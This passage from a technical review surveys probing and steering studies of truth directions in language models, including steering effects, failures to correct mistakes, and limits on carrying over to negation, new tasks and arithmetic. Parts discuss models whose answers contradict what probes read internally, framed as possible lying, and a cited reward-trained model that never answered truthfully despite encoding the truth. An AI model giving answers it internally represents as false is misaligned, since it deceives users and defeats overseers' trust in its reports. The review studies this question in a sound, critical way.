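An NIE of 0 means that the push had no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that PD⁻ is −0.50, PD⁺ is 0.50, and adding θ raises the value for false statements to 0.27. The NIE is then (0.27 + 0.50) / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.77, which is the fraction of the gap between PD⁻ and PD⁺ that the push closed, not the share of labels that flipped. If TRUE and FALSE share all the probability, the push raised the probability of TRUE for false statements from 25% to 63.5%, compared with 75% for true statements.

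| Direction trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
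| "Larger than" | Mass-mean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These large effects from a single direction are good evidence that the model uses something along it to label statements. They are also relevant to misrepresentation, because an activation that wrongly marks a statement as true leads the model to treat the statement as true.

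In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from the city list had several times the effect of the logistic regression direction, although the two kinds of probe classify the Spanish sentences about equally well. The earlier example with two-number activations suggests why. In that example, a false statement about an Asian city is at (2, 3) and a true one is at (4, 3). Adding the mass-mean direction, (2, 0), moves the false statement exactly onto the true one. Adding the logistic regression direction, which is (1, −1) when scaled in the same way, gives (3, 2). The probe scores this point as fully true, but no statement in the example produces it, and if the later layers use only the first number, the addition has half the intended effect. In the 70B model, the two methods had similar effects.

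A direction that classifies statements more accurately doesn't reliably have a larger effect on the model's output. Training on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" ones made probes more accurate on the Spanish sentences, but it cut the effect of the mass-mean direction in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for this.

Marks and Tegmark tested only LLaMA-2 models. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later steered Llama 3 in a study of how such directions arise. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked at the gap between detecting and changing in three newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used a family of directions

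w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, this resembles the corrected mass-mean probe, and with a very large λ it is the plain difference between the averages. A stronger push changes more of everything, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. The direction that best detected true answers shifted the model's preference for them only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did. A weak effect from a good probe's direction is therefore not proof that the model ignores the information, because a neighbouring direction may work much better.

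One of Marks and Tegmark's results raises doubt about whether they isolated truth. They built a direction from text that states no facts, some of it ending in LLaMA-13B's most likely next token and some in its 100th most likely. Probes trained on this text were poor at recognizing true statements, and on some lists they did worse than chance. Yet the mass-mean direction from this text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, not very far behind the direction from cities. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish list (r = 0.95). The model's labels might therefore depend partly on how expected the last word is.

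Probability probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Training on cities both with and without "not" should cancel most of its influence, and the mass-mean direction from that list had the largest effects in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark's intervention used only sentences without "not". A cleaner test would use negated Spanish sentences, where truth and probability are negatively correlated (r = −0.89). Pushing the model towards truth should then change the label in the opposite way from pushing it towards likely text.

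The prompts also required the model to label statements as true or false. A model might compute whether a statement is true when it has to label it, but not use that information when it writes an ordinary answer.

### Steering free answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had already tried to steer ordinary answers. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and the best one was 83.3% accurate. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model wrote, added to each head's output

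α · σ · θ

Here θ is the mass-mean direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along θ, and α, typically 15, sets the strength.

Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether the answers were true and whether they were informative. The main score multiplies the two rates, because a model could get a perfect truth rate by always writing "I have no comment". Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

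| Model | True answers | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 25.7% → 25.9% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The intervention greatly improved written answers, but LLaMA-7B hardly improved on the multiple-choice version, where the model scores a point if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Some of the gain in written answers probably came from greater caution. Vicuna's two scores imply that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%, too small a drop to explain the whole improvement. Showing LLaMA-7B some example questions and answers raised its combined score to 49.5%, more than the intervention did.

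Li and colleagues found that pushing the model along the mass-mean direction raised the combined score by about 12 points, while pushing it along a random direction raised it by less than one. But the random push also disturbed the model's predictions far less, so the larger gain could be due to the larger disturbance rather than the direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* uses a stricter control that measures how much more a push changes the probability of correct tokens than of random tokens.

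The intervention made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its average loss per token rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which means the typical probability it gave to the actual next token fell by about a quarter. Its accuracy on three other question sets rose by between 1.5 and 4.7 percentage points, so the direction helped somewhat beyond TruthfulQA.

Later studies found similar trade-offs. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that answers to TruthfulQA became less informative as the push grew stronger and was applied to more heads. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), stronger pushes on activations for other purposes, such as making text sadder, eventually made the output repetitive or nonsensical. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering can leave general abilities largely intact and still make a model easier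 to mislead with irrelevant material in its prompt. Gains on multiple choice have also stayed modest. The methods tested in *LinEAS* (2025) raised TruthfulQA accuracy by at most about 5% or 7%, depending on the scoring.

### Trying to correct mistakes

If a model makes mistakes because its activations misrepresent what is true, pushing those activations in the right direction should correct the mistakes. Attempts to do this have mostly failed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried it on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, at six strengths each, and corrected no false answers. The probes may have found something that merely accompanies false answers, or a fixed push at one layer and one token may be too crude to correct them.

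In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) measured smaller changes. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1,024 factual questions and compared the log-probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the model's activations along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Pushing along a direction that worked as a probe across all the kinds of truth they tested lowered it by 0.07. The pushes that helped had the largest effect where the model already favoured the right answer and almost none where it favoured the wrong one.

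Other models also carried information that had little bearing on what they wrote:

- In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear classifier perfectly separated made-up names from real ones, but pushing along its direction made models invent more, apparently because a mechanism that copies the name into the answer outweighed the signal.
- Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, could detect errors planted in a chain of arithmetic almost perfectly, but this didn't predict whether the final answer would be right.
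- *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a model that, after training with rewards, never answered truthfully in one type of trial. A linear classifier still recovered the truth perfectly, but adding its direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials.

Steering works on labels but rarely on answers. A fairly simple explanation is that a truth direction can only mark a statement as true or false. That is enough for choosing between TRUE and FALSE, but correcting a wrong name requires the right name, which the direction doesn't contain.

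An experiment on a different task fits this explanation. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models prompts that assigned obligations to different parties and asked which obligation belonged to whom. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often still recover the right obligation. Pushing the activation towards that obligation supplied the content of the answer and raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 percentage points on average.

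Sadeghi and Becker found that steering can make a model decline to answer. They steered models towards "unknown" along a direction based on which questions a model could answer correctly. The share of wrong answers that turned into "I don't know" or similar rose by 18 to 44 percentage points for answers the model gave inconsistently when asked repeatedly, but by only 2 to 5 points for answers it gave consistently. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even when the model had given one in another attempt, and steering in a random direction produced one about as often.

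### Why answers and probes disagree

A model can give an answer that a probe classifies as false, and some researchers have compared this to lying. Li and colleagues reported that their probes were 40 percentage points more accurate than LLaMA-7B's written answers. The two figures measure different tasks. The probe sorts finished answers into true and false, so guessing would get about half right. The model has to produce its own answers to questions designed to mislead.

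Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made a closer comparison, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They asked each model to choose between two answers and trained a linear probe to judge the same answers. In their illustration, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe favours "no". They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

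- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer confidently, and the probe is unsure.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model and the probe each do better on different questions.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right.

| Questions | GPT2-XL's answers | GPT2-XL probe | GPT-J's answers | GPT-J probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
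| SciQ (school science) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Only the last kind resembles lying, and it was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. The models did little better than guessing on that dataset, so the prompt may have failed to get them to do the task. Liu, Casper and colleagues used one prompt format per experiment and thought a better one would probably change the CREAK results.

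Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. The probes had also trained on many labelled examples of the task, while the models had seen none. When the group fine-tuned GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six cases, raising accuracy for GPT-J on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. The model's answers therefore drew on some information that the probe missed, which counts against the view that the probe reads the model's real opinion and the answer conceals it.

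Newer models show a larger gap. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as a case where some function of a model's internal activity ranks answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. In three models, internal scores did better than every external measure the study tried, with an average relative gap of 40%. This is good evidence that models contain factual information that their answers don't reflect. To be lying, a model would also have to give the false answer because it is false or because of what the listener will come to believe. An answer can also be wrong because a familiar phrase or a frequently repeated name influences the next token more than the information the probe detects.

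## Where the direction stops carrying over

A truth direction is most useful if it also works on statements unlike the ones used to find it. For example, a probe trained on number comparisons can classify Spanish translations as correct or incorrect. But some directions fail on new material, sometimes after a change as small as adding the word "not".

A probe can fail this way because it relied on a feature that happened to accompany truth in its training list, in which case a better list should fix the problem. The model may also represent truth differently for the new statements, or not at all. To find out, researchers can train a second probe on the new statements. If that probe fails too, the activations probably contain no simple truth signal for those statements. If it succeeds, the activations do contain such a signal, and researchers can then train one probe on both kinds of statement.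 If this probe works on both, they share a direction that the first probe missed.

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA-30B, a 60-layer model from Meta. They trained ten probes at each of three late layers on statements about cities, animals and other topics, and kept the best. These probes classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann then changed sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

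About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have got about half right. A probe that does clearly worse must be detecting something that correlates with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. A likely candidate is the association between names such as "Paris" and "France", which adding "not" doesn't change.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, t for truth and a for how strongly the names are associated. A mass-mean probe trained on the first two sentences in the table has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). Its score is 2t + 4a, and a positive score means "true".

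| Statement | True | Activation (t, a) | Score with (2, 4) | Score with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan. | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France. | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The probe gets both negated sentences wrong because association affects the score more than truth does. If the training list contains all four sentences, the average activations are (1, 0) for the true ones and (−1, 0) for the false ones. The direction is then (2, 0), which classifies every sentence correctly.

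A few negated sentences would not be enough. If a fraction f of the training sentences are negated, the direction is (2, 4(1 − 2f)), which classifies negated sentences correctly only when f is above 3/8. This may help explain why accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to a training set of about 16,000 ordinary ones. They concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth, but only about 3% of the training sentences were negated. Their probes were small neural networks, so the 3/8 threshold doesn't apply exactly, but accuracy might well have been higher with a more balanced training set. Marks and Tegmark's training set had as many negated sentences as ordinary ones, and their probes classified almost all the negated Spanish sentences correctly.

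Vicidomini measured a much more complete reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction t_G, which combines both kinds, had an AUC of 0.95 on the negated statements. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415, where 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposite. In the two-number example, the directions (2, 4) and (2, −4) have a cosine of −0.6, which exaggerates the conflict somewhat.

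Methods that don't use labels are more exposed to this problem. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to statements and their negations, the probes achieved a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without "not" and 0.04 to sentences with it. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though CCS includes a step meant to prevent this. Vicidomini similarly mixed affirmative and negated pairs and took the direction along which their differences were largest. This direction was almost the same as t_P (cosine 0.96), which reverses when a statement is negated, and had little in common with t_G (0.16).

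Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested probes on negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes separated true from false about as well as on the original statements. The information is therefore still present under negation, at least in that model, and the group attributes the earlier failure to the trained probe. The success of t_G and of Marks and Tegmark's mixed training shows that original and negated statements share a direction in the models tested, though the retraining result alone doesn't show this.

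### Model size and layer

Another reply is that the failure comes from the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on eight Llama models, using affirmative statements about each of six topics, then tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements.

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
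| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-chat onwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough and that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random parameters, probes on one topic had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. So the direction comes from training, and the probe cannot create it by itself.

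The trend with model size is encouraging, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, a low bar. They also read each model at a single layer, and the choice of layer can decide the outcome. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sentences about cities had an AUC near 0 on negated ones from layer 4 to layer 10, while the same kind of probe worked well on both in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues read this model around layer 12, where the direction that reverses with "not" is still about as strong as the general one. Their probes might have succeeded on some of the failed topics a few layers later.

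Probes can also work less well if they read layers too late in the model. In 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, Vicidomini's truth signal was clearest between about a third and two thirds of the way through the layers, and then faded. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's activation separately. When Vicidomini switched off this part in the three layers after the peak, the AUC at the end of that stretch rose in all nine models tested. In Llama-3.2-1B it rose from 0.55 to 0.74. The feed-forward parts seem to overwrite some of the information about the statement, perhaps as the model shifts to predicting the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, which may have made truth harder to detect.

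If a truth direction fails to carry over at one layer, that is weak evidence against a shared truth signal. The evidence is stronger if the researchers tried many layers and found none that worked.

### Adding an instruction

The prompt also changes the direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France," with the same sentences placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions for recalled facts in the two settings were almost at right angles. A probe trained on bare sentences lost much of its accuracy at some layers when the question and cue were present.

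Differently worded questions led to similar directions. Asking the question without the cue gave nearly the same direction as bare sentences. The cue probably matters because it makes the verdict the next thing to write, so the activation also contains information about the coming "yes" or "no". But the cue doesn't explain the whole change, because a meaningless opening sentence with the same cue changed the direction less than the question did.

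New probes trained for each setting still separated true statements from false ones, so the instruction doesn't destroy the information. But the need for new probes is evidence against a single direction that researchers could find once and use with any prompt.

### Different tasks

Directions can also differ between tasks even when the layer and prompt format stay the same. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from seven datasets and trained a linear probe for each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was right. Probes for three general-knowledge datasets worked on one another's questions, but those for biology and mathematics mostly worked only on the kind of question they were trained on. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the pairs with higher similarity tended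 to transfer better. Armstrong and colleagues found even less overlap between directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA. No cosine similarity exceeded 0.31 in any of five models, and most were below 0.17.

Two directions can have a low cosine and still share a component. If association were only as strong as truth in the two-number example, the directions for ordinary and negated sentences would be (2, 2) and (2, −2). Their cosine is zero, yet they have the same truth component. Two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is much larger than chance would produce.

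Pooling the tasks is a better test, because features that accompany correct answers in only one task should tend to cancel out. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it did considerably worse than a probe trained on that dataset. The best weighted combination they found of the six separate directions also did worse than that probe. More complex probes, built from 16 small neural networks, did no better. With default thresholds, the pooled probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of runs. This is fairly strong evidence that any component shared by all seven tasks is weak.

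These probes, however, predicted whether the model had answered correctly, not whether a given statement was true. Answering correctly also depends on how hard the question is. Signs of difficulty in a mathematics problem may look nothing like those in a biology question, even if the model represents the truth of a finished statement the same way in both subjects. Poulis and colleagues therefore treat predicting correct answers and judging statements as separate problems. Six datasets may also be too few. Liu, Chen and colleagues' probes improved as the researchers added more kinds of task, though only to about 70% to 77% accuracy.

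Bao and colleagues offer the best evidence that the direction does carry over. They trained probes on simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. These probes generally did better than ones trained on MMLU itself, which is hard to explain unless the two kinds of material share some signal. The same approach gave a more modest result on trivia answers written by the model. About 55% of these answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, so it kept 93% of the right answers but rejected only about a third of the wrong ones.

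Recalled facts don't all share exactly the same direction either. Vicidomini fitted a separate direction to each of 33 kinds of fact, such as people's mother tongues, the makers of products and the continents places belong to. The directions differed, but the pattern of similarities between them was much the same across all 14 models, with an average correlation of 0.80 after correcting for measurement noise. A single direction fitted to a mixture of obscure facts and common misconceptions had an AUC of only 0.64, against 0.84 for a full linear probe. There may be a family of related directions, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also suggest, rather than a single direction or a set of unrelated ones.

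What carries over between tasks may be the model's own verdict. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated this from actual correctness in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question, then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. That gives four groups of answers:

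| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Most ordinary probes learn from lists dominated by A and D, where correctness and the model's judgement agree. With μ for the average activation of a group, Lu computed a direction for each:

judgement: ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

correctness: ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

A direction that tracks correctness should rank group B (right answers that the model rejected) above group C (wrong answers that it accepted), and one that tracks the model's judgement should do the reverse. In every model, the judgement direction from mathematics worked on film questions, and vice versa. The correctness direction did worse than chance in every case, sometimes only slightly. Even a mass-mean probe trained only on correctness labels ranked C above B in all eight tests across subjects.

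Lu used only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, and only judgements it made with high confidence, so the study doesn't show how common such conflicts are. The result also doesn't rule out a truth representation, because Harding's third condition requires that when a model is mistaken, its representation of truth should be mistaken too. But the result does mean that a direction's success on a new task is not enough to show that it tracks correctness in the world.

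### Unfamiliar wording

If a signal depended only on what a statement means, rewording the statement would not change it. Haller and colleagues tested this on ten models and four sets of statements. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to the statements, rearranged them into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so accuracy could not drop just because a probe trained on the original wording was being used on unfamiliar text.

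To measure how unfamiliar the text was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p over the tokens)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In a family of models with public training data, perplexity correlated strongly with how rare the statement's word sequences were in that data.

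On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with AUCs of at least 0.96. AUC fell as perplexity rose for linear probes, neural networks and direct questions to the model. It fell about as steeply for exam questions the model had answered correctly as for the whole set. The signal was no more robust for common topics. It started strong for school history questions but fell sharply, while it held up well for sociology.

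Because the group retrained its probes, these results are evidence of a weakness in the model's representation itself. But some of the loss may come from damage to the statements. A typo in a city's name can remove the fact the model needs, and machine translation can change what a sentence claims. Translation also reduced the AUC without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the full explanation.

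The effect of model size is unclear. The neural-network probes lost accuracy fastest in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, which seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that larger models are more consistent. But when Haller and colleagues asked the Llama models directly whether statements were true, the larger ones lost slightly less accuracy. The 70B model's activations also contain more numbers, so its probes may have needed more training examples. It seems clear that probes work best on short, conventional sentences, which are what most of the lists of statements contain.

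### Recalled facts and computed results

The direction is most limited when a model can't simply recall whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues built tasks that require progressively more steps. For some statements, a model only had to recall where one or two cities are. For others, it had to count how many cities in a list are in a given country, or work out a sum. The false sums were wrong by at most ten, so a rough estimate wouldn't be enough.

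The table gives the share of all variation in the activations that lay along each task's own truth direction, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| One fact with "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Counting two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
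| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

A probe can still work when the share is small. It separates true from false one-step sums well, even though their share is only 1.0%. True and false statements overlap more as the number of operations increases. A probe trained on two-step sums had an AUC below 0.65 on three-step sums. When the prompt included an instruction to assess the statement, even a probe trained on three-step sums reached an AUC of only 0.59 on other three-step sums.

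In the counting tasks, performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities. With two cities, a model can check each one without keeping a count. A probe trained on these short lists had an AUC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. So the model has some information about whether the longer counts are right, but most of it does not lie along the direction that works for the shorter ones. Better training on simple facts would not fix this. The difficulty appeared in all four models studied, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters.

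There are at least two possible explanations for the weak signal on long sums. The model may work out the answer but represent its truth in a form that a linear probe at the last token can't read, or it may fail to work out the answer, leaving nothing for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't measure how often the models could judge these statements correctly, so their results don't show which explanation applies. Vicidomini recommends first testing whether a model can do the reasoning, because Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to complete simple deductions about made-up objects in an informal check. Vicidomini has also proposed comparing pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", and predicts that the truth direction for arithmetic will partly resemble those for recalled facts, but nobody has reported the result yet.

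If the signal is reliable mainly for recalled facts, it is least reliable for the new claims a reader would need it to assess. A model can classify "Paris is in France" as true because that fact appears in many texts. A new claim may follow from or contradict several facts the model has retained, but the model has to combine them to determine this. Detecting many signs that nobody checked a claim also requires combining information. Detecting that an estimate of 12% lies outside an interval of 15% to 20% takes one or two comparisons, which the model may be able to make, but detecting that a report's subtotals don't add up to its final figure takes a longer calculation.

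This limit especially matters in pretraining, where a model processes each passage without writing out any reasoning. If judging a claim takes several steps, the model may have no usable truth signal when it learns from that claim. Models that reason in writing before answering have an advantage because they can write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. The last step may then be as simple as comparing two numbers. Poulis and colleagues didn't test such models, so it is still unknown whether a truth direction found on simple facts would also work at the end of a written calculation.

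## How training on unlabelled text can produce the direction

Bao and colleagues' test with random parameters showed that the truth direction comes from training, even though no labels in the training text mark the true statements. The Golden Gate Bridge example explains why a model would retain the right opening year, but not why a wrong opening year and a wrong Spanish translation should shift the activations in a similar way. Training would produce such a general signal only if the signal improved predictions.

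Two groups have proposed how training on unlabelled text could produce the direction. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. A text that calls the Moon landing a hoax may go on to call the Earth flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second. Joshi and colleagues suggest that models learn to recognize types of speaker, and that speakers who are usually right have enough in common to form one type.

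### A world of four-token texts

Ravfogel and colleagues tested their idea in a very small artificial world. Every text has four tokens, x y x′ y′, which are a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example is "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x).

For each text, a program first makes a random choice, T. With probability ρ the text is truthful, and both attributes are correct. Otherwise the program draws both attributes at random from the full list. The text never includes T, and it has no source names or differences in style that would reveal it, so a model can only infer T by comparing the first attribute with facts it has learned.

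### How much a model gains by tracking truth

Suppose a model has memorized every g(x), and there are A possible attributes. If the model ignores T, the best it can do for the fourth token is to give the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/A. When A is large, its average loss is approximately

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/A] = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A

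where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) is the entropy of T, a measure of how uncertain T is.

A model that has inferred T assigns probability 1 to the correct attribute in a truthful text, so its loss is 0. In a random text it assigns probability 1/A to every attribute, so its loss is log A. Its average loss is therefore (1 − ρ) log A, which is exactly H(ρ) lower than the loss of a model that doesn't track T.

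The table shows how much the loss falls, in bits. A token has a loss of one bit when the model gave it a probability of one half.

| Share of truthful texts, ρ | Saving on a truthful text | Saving on a random text | Average saving, H(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 | 10.0 | 0.01 |

At ρ = 0.99, most of the gain comes from the 1% of texts that are random. On those texts, a model that ignores T assigns high probability to the memorized attribute and incurs a high loss. The model can get nearly all of this gain without being given T, because a random first attribute matches the correct one in only one of every A texts on average.

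### Recall, compare, normalize

To see how a model might work out T, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model with a single layer that gives equal weight to every token so far. They then inspected the parameters it had learned. A subject such as "France" adds a signal for its correct attribute, "Paris", and subtracts a signal for itself. An attribute does the reverse: it subtracts a signal for itself and adds one for the subject it belongs to. After a subject x and an attribute y, the sum is

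ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

Here e(·) and u(·) are orthogonal directions that represent tokens as inputs and as possible outputs, g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and the four coefficients are positive. For "France, Paris" the terms largely cancel. For "France, Rome" they leave signals for Paris and Italy and against France and Rome. The squared length of ζ is therefore larger by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ for a false pair.

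A linear probe can't yet use this difference. At this point the activation is the sum of a part that depends only on the subject and a part that depends only on the attribute. So the activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". A linear probe's scores for the two sets must also have equal totals, so it can't score both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

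The model then normalizes the activation by dividing it by its length. Suppose all four coefficients are 1 and the activation also has a constant component, which is 1 in every text. A true pair leaves no other components, so the length is 1 and the constant component stays at 1. A false pair leaves four more components of size 1, so the length is √5 and the constant component shrinks to 0.45. A linear probe can therefore separate true from false using the constant component alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their one-layer model has a linear truth direction with normalization but not without it.

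Normalization also makes the signal useful. After a true pair, dividing by a smaller length leaves a stronger signal for the second subject's correct attribute, so the model predicts that attribute more confidently. After "France, Rome", the scores for "Paris" and for the second subject's correct attribute are tied, and the model spreads its probability more widely. In this small world, the model both represents truth and uses the representation, so it meets Harding's first two conditions.

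This mechanism detects whether a subject and an attribute belong together, which is the same as truth only because no text in this world contains "not". In ordinary language, it would mark "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences make the same error. The mechanism also needs a stored answer to compare against, which may help explain why truth directions work better for recalled facts than for long sums.

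### Two phases of training

In further experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the model's parameters, including those that determine which tokens it attends to. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, training had two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model memorized the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability of nearly 1, even in random texts. A linear probe could not tell truthful texts from random ones until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, of which about 10,000 were random. The model's confidence in random texts fell at about the same time.

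The order makes sense because a model can't compare an attribute with the correct one before it has learned the correct one. A larger share of truthful texts delayed the second phase, but the truth direction still appeared at ρ = 0.999. It didn't appear when every text was truthful, which fits the entropy calculation, since H(1) = 0. The group's analysis suggests that such a model learns to ignore the first pair. When the group fixed the attention in the one-layer model, a direction emerged even from truthful texts alone, so a direction can also arise as a by-product of how a model stores facts.

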